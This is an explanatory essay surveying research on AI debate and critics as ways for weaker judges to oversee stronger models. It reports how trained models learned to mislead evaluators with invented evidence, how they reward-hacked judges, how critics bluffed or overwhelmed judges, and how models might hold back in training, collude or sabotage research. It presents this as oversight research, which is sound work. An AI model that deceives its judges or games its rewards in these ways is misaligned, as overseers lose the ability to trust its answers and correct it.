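The table suggests that debate helps most when the judge cannot read the source. In that case, debaters not only argue but also give the judge evidence they could not otherwise have seen.

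To separate the effects of quotations and arguments, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo debate with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. Judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations. Adding arguments made them less accurate, because the arguments helped the debater with the wrong answer more. Judges who saw arguments without checked quotations did worst. When the judge has no other access to the story, a dishonest debater can invent a different plot if nobody checks its quotations.

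Even the weakest judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment was more accurate when able to read the article than after a debate about it. For these questions, debate was a partial substitute for reading, which is useful when the source is too long to read and the judge trusts quotations from it. The result is much weaker evidence that debate helps a judge who has all the information but cannot follow the reasoning.

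Hidden text also helps to explain why skill mattered so much in one experiment and so little in the other. If skill means finding the right passage, it helps honest debaters more than liars, because a liar can't quote decisive evidence that doesn't exist. In a dispute about a mathematical step that everyone can see, there may be no such passage to find. But hidden text can't explain every difference. Parrish and colleagues' judges hadn't read the whole text either, and debate didn't help them, perhaps because the debates were so short.

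### Defending answers that one knows to be wrong

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who had to defend the wrong answer. This makes consultancy a weak baseline, because a model that chose its own answer would often be right more than half the time.

Kenton and colleagues therefore also examined *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses itself, and *open debate*, in which one debater defends its own choice and the other has to oppose it. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images.

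Judges in open consultancy were about as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were much better at noticing wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so they were not always more accurate overall. If the first speaker is right 88% of the time, there are about seven right answers for every wrong one. Open debate then improves accuracy only if judges gain more than seven percentage points on the wrong answers for every point they lose on the right ones. On the questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate.

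A developer may still prefer open debate for training, because a judge who accepts a model's mistakes also rewards them.

Forcing a model to lie can also make the truth advantage look larger than it is. AI companies train their models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. The researchers reduced this tendency by changing the instructions and choosing plausible wrong answers. If some of it remained, the measured *a* would reflect both how much harder it is to defend a falsehood and how little practice these models have at doing so. The effect of inexperience could disappear in a model that had learned to deceive. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to win, which gives them that practice.

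### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debate without hidden text or forced lying. A *proposer* writes its own solution to a problem and argues for it. A *critic*, another copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees and argues for its own opinion. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the whole exchange, and judges whether the solution is correct. Consultancy works the same way but without the critic.

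The problems came from a set of 976 competitive programming problems and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 abstract puzzles. A programming solution is correct if it passes hidden tests, and a puzzle solution is correct if it is exactly the right grid. Programs could therefore check every solution and show whether the judge had been right.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1* instead of plain accuracy, which prevents a judge from scoring well by always giving the same verdict. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for "incorrect", for example, combines the share of rejected solutions that were wrong with the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of about 42.5%.

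They tested five pairs of models. These are the gains in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy, with 95% confidence intervals:

- Qwen3.5-122B judged by Qwen3.5-35B, on programming: 14.0 points (10.5 to 17.8)
- Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash, on puzzles: 14.0 points (6.1 to 22.7)
- Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Claude Opus 4.5, on puzzles: 15.7 points (6.2 to 25.8)
- gpt-oss-120B judged by gpt-oss-20B, on programming: 1.4 points (−0.9 to 3.7)
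- Qwen3.5-35B judged by Qwen3-4B, on programming: −0.2 points (−3.4 to 3.1)

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairs. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected barely changed. For training, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones, because accepting a wrong solution rewards bad work, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

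Opus 4.5, by contrast, rejected too many correct solutions when it saw only the solution. When it also read the critic's first message, its acceptance rate rose by 33 percentage points for correct solutions and by about 9 points for wrong ones.

#### A better critic and a judge who checks

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said.

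The first condition is stricter than it may seem. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. It solved 60% to 74% of the problems and correctly classified 76% to 91% of the solutions. But a critic that finds flaws well adds little if the judge finds them equally well. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic and the judge classified solutions about equally well.

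For the second condition, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and noted whether it had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairs, judges did this in 91% to 100% of the reviewed debates. The other two judges did this less often when a critic was involved. The rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. These two judges tended to summarise what the critic had said and treat it as testimony.

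Elasky and colleagues describe one example of each kind in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plainer account of the same work. The first problem is to construct a tree, a branching diagram of *n* connected points. Each point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it. The sizes of all the subtrees must add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program treated the task as impossible only if *s* was smaller than *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the program on the sample cases and accepted it.

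The critic pointed out that the sizes always add up to at least 2*n* − 1. With three points, the smallest total is five, made up of three for the top point and one for each of the two points below it. A total of three is therefore impossible, but the program would try to produce it if asked. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, tested this case and rejected the program. It didn't need to solve the original problem, because checking the objection took only simple arithmetic.

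In the second example, gpt-oss-20B judged a program that worked for every positive whole number but failed for 0. The critic correctly pointed this out. The judge then wrote out a table of checks that included 0, but filled it in as though the program had a separate instruction for 0, which it did not. The judge confidently dismissed the critic's objection, although the judge could have confirmed it by reading the code.

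This example shows that a judge can fail to use a good objection, but the five pairs don't show how much that matters in general. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and both failed in the other two. The first condition alone could explain all five results, because a judge gains little from a critic that is no better than itself, whether or not it checks the critic's claims. To test the second condition separately, researchers would need a judge that fails to check the claims of a clearly better critic. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate their conditions from general ability. They also acknowledge that five pairs can support a hypothesis but not establish a law.

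#### Changing the judge

Another of their experiments supports the first condition. They kept the transcripts of the Qwen3.5-122B debates and replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B itself. The macro-F1 for consultancy rose from 69.2% to 80.5%, and the macro-F1 for debate stayed at about 83%. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could find most of the mistakes without help.

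The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example. Elasky and colleagues found that this made Qwen3.5-35B overrule proposers who were right. With simpler instructions, the model did much better in consultancy and slightly better in debate, so the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. They consider this lower figure the more reliable estimate for that pair.

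The truth advantage therefore depends on the judge as well as the debaters. The model above treats *a* as a single number, but the same transcripts can produce a large advantage with one judge and almost none with another. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% in one comparison but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance. The paper also accounts for what judges believed before the debate, which matters a lot when they already hold a strong opinion.

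#### One objection is enough

Elasky and colleagues also tried stopping the debate after the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, judges did about as well as with the full debate and gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues had found no significant difference between one round and three, and extra rounds did not make Khan and colleagues' AI judges more accurate.

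These results fit poorly with the 2018 argument, which relies heavily on replies. But a judge who can check an objection herself may not need to hear the reply. In the vacation debate, she could look up how long an expedited passport takes. Replies should matter more when the objection is too difficult for the judge to check, which is not true of a programming problem with a small counterexample. Elasky and colleagues add that replies might still be useful in training, which they did not test.

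Their results give a developer a procedure that takes less work than a full debate: producing an answer, asking for one independent criticism, and showing both to the judge. They recommend first checking, on problems with known answers, that the critic is better than the judge and that the judge examines the critic's claims. Such problems are harder to find for work like research plans, where debate would be most useful.

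Adding a second consultant did not have the same effect as adding a critic. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants on the programming problems, each defending its own solution, Qwen3.5-35B did no better than with one consultant, and Qwen3-4B did worse.

### Letting the speakers change their minds

Elasky and colleagues' critic can agree with the proposer, but neither may change position once the debate has begun. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction too. Two AI consultants that have given different answers look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which they disagree. After each exchange, each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the final answer. This is closer to deliberation than to debate,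 although a judge still decides at the end.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. The consultants were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, got only about 20% right without help.

Judges were right 62.1% of the time on average with disagreement resolution, but 49.2% of the time with debate, in which each consultant had to keep defending its first answer. That is about as accurate as choosing between the two answers at random. Debate even did worse than showing the judge two separate arguments with no interaction, which gave 57.0%.

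Unlike in most of the earlier debates, the two speakers here were different models. Kimi, for example, had the right answer about twice as often as GLM. If one model is also the better debater, its skill adds to the truth advantage when it is right and reduces it when it is wrong. The ban on changing sides also brings back forced advocacy, since a consultant that has recognised its mistake must keep defending it. The result is evidence against this kind of debate, but not necessarily against debate between equally skilled speakers who are allowed to concede.

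The judge contributed little to the success of disagreement resolution. The consultants ended up agreeing on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. A developer who knew which consultant was usually better could have skipped the discussion and used that consultant's first answer, which was right 64.6% of the time. Discussion was more accurate than the better consultant's first answer in the GLM and Kimi pair (67.6% compared with 64.9%) but less accurate in the other pair (56.5% compared with 64.4%).

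The losses came mostly from what Jiang and colleagues call *agreement traps*, in which the consultant with the right answer gives it up. The judge could not have spotted these traps from the consultants' stated confidence. Consultants reported their confidence as high, medium or low, which the researchers converted to 75%, 50% and 25% and scored by squared error. A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it must have been almost equally confident in both cases. This also weakens the theoretical case for the method, because Jiang and colleagues' proof that it beats debate for weak judges assumes that the consultants' confidence is reasonably accurate.

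For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, disagreement resolution did 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest judges but about 3 points worse with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable judge can learn from watching two speakers attack each other's arguments, while a weak judge finds it easier to deal with a single agreed answer.

They also assume that the consultants follow their instructions and reason reliably. Irving and colleagues made debate competitive to avoid depending on this. A consultant that wants a false answer to win only has to convince the other consultant, because a judge who accepts almost every agreed answer is unlikely to reject it.

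## What happens when models are trained to win

The models in those experiments did not learn from winning. In training, every win changes the model, so a trick that hardly affects a test can become common without anyone, including the model, intending it. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a model's ordinary answers but always accepts the one answer in a thousand that contains a certain trick. In a test, the trick would barely change the model's acceptance rate. But if each round of training scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to how often the judge accepts it, more than half of the answers will contain the trick after 14 rounds.

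Whether training favours true answers depends on the two probabilities in the consultancy formula, p_T for accepting a correct answer and p_F for accepting a wrong one. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, these are also the average rewards, so a model gains only p_T − p_F on average by being right. That gain shrinks if p_F rises or p_T falls. Researchers have now seen models learn to defend their mistakes, which raises p_F, and opponents learn to persuade the judge to reject any answer, which lowers p_T.

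### Rewarding what people approve of

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied training on human approval without an opponent. They trained one small language model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and another to write programs.

For the questions, the researchers tried two rewards, both from models that predict human judgments. One model was trained on people's verdicts about similar answers, and the other on votes from a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly rely on a few simple tests.

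Thirty-five freelancers and ten students then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question, with access to the passage, or ten minutes per program, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
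|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Questions, votes on chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% and 47.9% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

The models became barely more accurate. Training mainly raised p_F, and in one case the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models defended wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests.

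When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead of approved ones, the models did become more accurate, and they misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The evaluators would probably have caught more mistakes with more time, but companies also collect many of their ratings from people in a hurry.

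### Training both debaters

In a debate, an opponent can point out such mistakes, but training also makes the opponent better at tricking the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first to show that judges can become more accurate when debaters train to win. Arnesen, Rein and Michael started with a small version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and trained it to imitate earlier debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then debated itself about stories that the judge could read only in quotations.

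At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers continued the debate from both. They then trained the model to prefer whichever version left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had first trained on human verdicts because the ordinary version accepted 72% of consultants' answers when only half were right.

The fully trained debater beat the untrained one in 82.5% of debates, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with two trained debaters than with two untrained ones. The debaters had practised defending wrong answers as often as right ones, so inexperience at lying does not fully explain the advantage of arguing for the right answer. In consultancy, training also made the model more persuasive, raising its acceptance rate from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

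Debaters and consultants learned different habits from training. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. Trained consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated their first. The researchers also tested the models with GPT-4o, a judge that had not been used in training. The debaters who did well with one judge also did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Consultants had apparently learned more about the weaknesses of the judge they were trained with.

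The opponent's *replies* added little to the judges' accuracy, however. Judges were right 77% of the time in debates and 75% when they read side by side the arguments of two consultants who never saw each other's. Accuracy was 72% when the researchers averaged two separate consultancies, and 68% with a single consultant. Debates with only one speech per side, and so no replies, produced equally accurate verdicts. The judge benefited mainly from seeing the evidence for both answers. As in the tests without training, this may apply only when the debaters can read something that the judge cannot.

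### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a much more capable model on problems with no hidden text. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model judges the answers in place of people.) The debate works as follows:

1. Alice, the generator, writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem.
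2. Bob, the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in her favour. Bob's reward is 1 − *r*.

If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. One model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both Alice and Bob and learns from both roles. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is *frozen*, meaning that training never changes it. Working alone, the judge solves about two-thirds of the problems. The debaters' model starts slightly below that level but soon exceeds it.

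The researchers compared debate with a baseline without Bob, and with training that rewards Alice for matching the answer key. Training on the answer key shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge. In the other two conditions, they used the key only to measure the results.

As in the 2018 proposal, only Alice's opening answer matters once training is over. The main measure of success is therefore how often that answer is correct, whereas earlier experiments measured how often the judge was correct. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues the case as strongly as possible whatever the facts, though a prosecutor might be closer. They don't mind if Bob lies, as long as Alice's answers improve.

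#### Measuring the judge

Kenton and colleagues measure reward hacking by the fall in the judge's *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which shows how closely verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number the judge rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, and FP is the number the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and one who is always wrong scores −1.

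Suppose Alice solves 70 problems out of 100, and the judge accepts 60 of her correct solutions and 6 of her wrong ones. The MCC is 0.64. Alice then becomes more persuasive without solving any more problems, and the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.66 to 0.93, but the MCC falls to 0.33. A developer who saw only the reward would think she had improved.

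#### What happened during training

Something similar happened in the baseline. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. More and more of her solutions contained text that served only to influence the verdict. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was only 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since the judge was frozen, this change must have come from the solutions it read.

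With Bob in the game, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak. On problems that she had not met in training, her peak accuracy was 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost by not having the key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

This percentage is less precise than it looks, because it is a ratio of two small differences and the researchers trained only one model on the answer key. Another answer-key run that peaked one point higher would have made the share 37%. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak really is higher than the baseline's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

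The stability is more important than the two extra points. A developer can tell when accuracy peaks, and stop training there, only if the task has an answer key. Developers would need debate for tasks without one, and on those the baseline model would keep getting worse while its reward went up.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton also worry that when a judge rewards a model's tricks, the model could carry the habit into other work. For example, a programming assistant that often gets away with altering the tests its code must pass might come to act as though the end justifies the means. They suspect that a model under strong enough training will find the flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

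Another result helps explain why these tricks spread so easily. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, Alice's gains from the answer key carried over much less well to new problems, while her gains from the judge's reward declined less. Their explanation is that a judge's weakness is likely to be the same across problems, whereas each problem may need different mathematics.

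Two simpler remedies without a critic both did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one. In the other, Alice had to write her solution in short numbered steps.

### Restraining the critic

Debate worked in this experiment only because the researchers restricted Bob. In early runs without a length limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques, the judge gave too much weight to their length, and he won on almost every problem. Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then penalised him for exceeding a word limit, and limits of 50, 100 and 150 words worked about equally well. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless it is restricted.

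Bob has the advantage of speaking second. Alice must write a solution that will survive any critique, while Bob can fit his critique to the solution she wrote. A word limit reduces this advantage, but it can also prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake.

The researchers usually instructed Bob to be an honest broker, confirming correct solutions and criticising only errors that matter. Early in training he often conceded. But his reward was higher when Alice lost, and by the end he rarely conceded and behaved just as he did when instructed to argue against her. Some of his objections were good, such as pointing out a step Alice had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, which occasionally won him a vote but seldom a majority.

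Elasky and colleagues suggest discouraging quibbling by training critics with a reward for objections that the judge can test, such as a counterexample that breaks a program, and not for disagreement in general. They would also let judges conclude that neither side has supported its case. Kenton and colleagues briefly tried a version of debate that allowed draws, and it did no better than the baseline.

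#### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Bob relied mostly on bluffing, for example by claiming that Alice had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Even so, Alice's accuracy held up better with Bob than without him.

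Accuracy held up better still when Alice could reply to the critique. Training with the weakened judge then produced almost the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no reply. The judge also paid more attention to the mathematics, although Alice's replies were often as aggressive as Bob's critiques. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference. This supports the idea that replies matter mainly when the judge cannot check an objection alone.

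#### Instructions to mislead

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy began much lower, but training brought it to about the same peak as before, because she earned more reward by ignoring the instruction. When they also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge did worse, but Alice still reached a similar peak.

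This shows that rewards can override an instruction. It is much weaker evidence about a model that has acquired a harmful goal of its own, and Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that two models that already had the goal of fooling the judge could easily cooperate to do it. They would therefore start debate training while a model is still well enough behaved not to collude.

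#### Convincing the judge of the truth

Finally, the researchers used the answer key to test whether Bob could become a better critic. They kept Alice's model fixed and rewarded Bob for saying correctly whether each of her solutions was right. He learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. They then rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, which meant supporting Alice when she was right and refuting her when she was wrong, but he improved only slowly.

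So it was easier for Bob to learn to recognise a correct solution than to convince the judge of it. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from its verdicts, or that its verdicts may have been too hard to change. In either case, a more knowledgeable critic might not make the judge much more accurate.

### Other attempts to train a critic

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a concurrent experiment, in which another team also trained one model to solve mathematics problems and criticise the solutions before a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate there too, but judge hacking got worse. The critic learned to make harsh, baseless objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

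The generator can learn mathematics from a judge who is getting worse, as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic's attacks reduce the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 80% to 30%, and of wrong ones from 30% to 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 20 percentage points, down from 50. The generator keeps learning, although more slowly and with more noise. If the critic won every time, the gap would be zero and the generator would learn nothing.

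According to Kenton and colleagues, the results differ because the other team's model could already solve and check most of the problems, while their own still had a lot to learn about both. They think the other team limited its model's reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) because of the model's existing ability, which made the experiment less realistic.

The rules for the critic probably mattered as well. In the other experiment, the critic could write several times as much as Google DeepMind's Bob and always had the last word. Bob also overwhelmed the judge when it had no word limit, and it bluffed in front of the weakened judge even with one. Unrestrained critics therefore learned largely the same behavior in both experiments, but the amount of harm they did differed. Researchers would have to change one difference at a time to find out which mattered most.

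#### Does the critic need training?

The research group Arcadia Alignment asked whether training the critic helps at all. Training runs are expensive, so the group imitated them with best-of-N sampling. For each of 28 problems in programming, abstract puzzles and formal mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, and a weaker judge scored each solution-critique pair. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer always submitted the best-scoring of several random drafts. Ten drafts raise the chance of submitting the judge's favourite of the 50 solutions from 2% to 18%. The researchers could select the critic's drafts in the same way or leave the critic unchanged.

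On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest made the proposer less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this drop, but also selecting the critic's most effective drafts made no measurable difference. Letting the proposer reply improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematics, where extra thinking time helped more than debate.

Google DeepMind's team reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, a critic that never learned did no better than no critic, so they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the proposer. The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-N sampling treats each problem separately, so a proposer can't discover a trick on one problem and use it on the next. In a training run, the proposer has time to learn what a fixed critic always overlooks. An untrained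 critic might therefore look good enough in a short test but fail later. Arcadia Alignment also warns that its method is too noisy to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

### What a developer would have to show

These experiments all use tasks with known answers. Before relying on debate for other tasks, a developer would need an argument that it will work when nobody can check the answers. Buhl and colleagues outline one as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use.

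They imagine an AI company that uses a system somewhat more capable than people to do its research on AI. The danger is that the system sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. It works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The developer has to defend four claims:

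1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well answer wrongly in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low after the system goes into use.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

#### Training and exploration

For the claim about play, the developer first needs a proof that models with realistic computing power could play that well, and must then show that training has levelled off at that standard. Kenton and colleagues tested for levelling off by matching each debater with opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through and Bob after about 25%, and the two did not appear to be cycling through the same strategies. But this doesn't show that they had reached the best possible play, and Bob's slow progress in convincing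 the judge of the truth suggests that better critics may exist but be hard to find through training.

Training can also level off because a model deliberately avoids certain strategies, which is called exploration hacking. One test Buhl and colleagues propose is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back a stronger strategy. Researchers would need to try such tests on models known to hold back. Brown, Kirch and colleagues set out to build models that persistently underperform on certain topics during debate training but not on others.

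#### From good play to true answers

The developer can't check the second claim by comparing the system's answers with the correct ones, because nobody knows the correct ones. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process that follows every branch of the argument and asks the judge about every end point. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process would, and that the process would mostly be right.

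The comparison depends on debaters being unable to win with obfuscated arguments, so Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used that protocol to train language models on questions about long texts. They report problems with the incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

The second half of the claim depends on the judge. If the judge is a model that imitates people, the developer has to show both that people make few systematic errors on these questions and that the model copies them accurately. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. The experiments with trained critics support that expectation, since a weakness in the judge that rarely shows in ordinary use can decide most debates after training.

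#### Use in practice

A system might behave well in training and differently afterwards, either because its new tasks are unlike the old ones or because it was only pretending. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose to keep training the model during use. Debates would evaluate every answer and action, and the developer would regularly update the model with the results. The stability that Google DeepMind observed matters a great deal under this plan, because a model that lost accuracy the longer it trained, as the baseline model did, would get worse the longer it stayed in use.

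For the claim about harm, the developer estimates how many bad actions successful sabotage would take and compares this with how many the system is likely to take undetected. If the system takes 10,000 actions in a session and debate misses one bad action in 1,000, about ten will go undetected. That may be acceptable if sabotage takes 50, but not if it takes five. Because nobody knows which mistakes the judge will miss, Buhl and colleagues assume each one does as much harm as possible. They also assume the system cannot continue a plan from one session to the next, which is why the company resets the data centre.

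As an extra check, another version of the model debates several times whether the finished paper contains false claims, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate missed a serious falsehood 20% of the time, and the misses were independent, five debates would all miss it in about one in 3,000 such papers. But a falsehood that exploits a fixed weakness in the judge could pass all five as easily as one.

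The last two claims fail if a single action could be disastrous, because retraining the system afterwards would come too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest some ideas for these cases, such as debating each proposed action before the system carries it out. But they conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, even for the isolated data centre.

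## The judge's prior beliefs and systematic errors

Repeating a debate, as Buhl and colleagues propose for a finished research paper, helps only with *random errors*, which vary from one debate to the next. A judge who makes a *systematic error* gets the same question wrong every time, perhaps because of something she believed before the debate began.

### A judge who is wrong 5% of the time

If a judge's errors are random and each answer she gives has a 5% chance of being wrong, whatever the question, then asking her the same question three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to 0.7%. Asking five times reduces it to about 0.1%.

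Suppose instead that she is always right about 95 questions in every hundred and always wrong about the other five. She may believe, for instance, that the city with the colder winter is always farther north. She gives the same answer every time, so repeating the questions leaves her error rate at 5%.

That rate might be acceptable if the questions she faced were chosen at random, but debaters influence which question a debate ends on. A dishonest debater who can steer towards any of 20 final questions needs only one that the judge gets wrong. If each question has a 5% chance of being one she gets wrong, there will be at least one in 64% of debates (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 100 questions to choose from, the figure is 99.4%. An honest opponent will try to steer elsewhere, so the dishonest debater won't always succeed, but training can lead debaters to the questions the judge gets wrong even if nobody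 else knows which ones they are.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, suggested a partial remedy in a 2025 post for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Debate is a substitute for a much longer procedure in which people are asked questions. Repeating the questions enough times can deal with random errors. Dealing with systematic errors would mean avoiding the questions that people get wrong, which Irving considers a demanding condition.

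He therefore assumes only that people don't make too many errors, in places nobody knows:

Pr(the human answer to *x* is wrong) ≤ ε, for questions *x* drawn from μ

The distribution μ describes how often each question comes up, and ε is a small fraction such as 5%. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Under the new rule, Bob may choose a set of questions and replace the human's answers to them with any he likes, as long as the set makes up no more than ε of the questions drawn from μ.

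If Alice's case for a false statement depends on human errors, Bob can overrule them, because they fall within the fraction of answers he may overrule. He can also abuse the rule by overruling correct answers. If there are 100 equally common questions and Bob may overrule five answers, he can defeat an honest argument that depends on a single answer, but not one that has 15 answers in its favour and needs only eight, because he can remove at most five, leaving ten. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that withstands errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

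Bob's set would be far too large to write down. Irving would instead save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and ask Cliff about each question, resetting him every time so that his answers stay consistent. Asking Cliff random questions drawn from μ would show whether he overrules too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

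Choosing μ is a more basic problem. μ could describe the questions people normally face or the questions that trained debaters ask them. People might be wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions, but if the debaters have learned to ask very strange ones, most of their questions could fall within that 1%. Developers can watch trained debaters to see what they ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

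A reader of the post asked how to measure ε without correct answers to compare with the human ones. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could supply better answers for comparison. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little. That would show roughly how much error the system can tolerate, but the true rate of human error might be higher.

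The reader also worried that Bob's allowance might be too generous. If μ covers every sort of question, the few that bear on one dispute may make up less than ε of the total. With ε at five per cent, for example, Bob could overrule every answer about the latitude of Rome, and Alice could win only by proving her case without human help.

### People who check a model's answer

Irving wants assumptions about human error that experiments can test. People who know a model is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it, one likely source of systematic error that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied in *Confirmation Bias*.

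They began by reanalysing a well-known 2022 result from Samuel Bowman and colleagues, who had found that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The reanalysis weakened this apparent evidence that people could question a model and catch its mistakes. On the factual questions, conversations that led to a correct answer were shorter, with 4.5 human messages on average compared with 5.6 for wrong answers, and people did best when they sent no messages.

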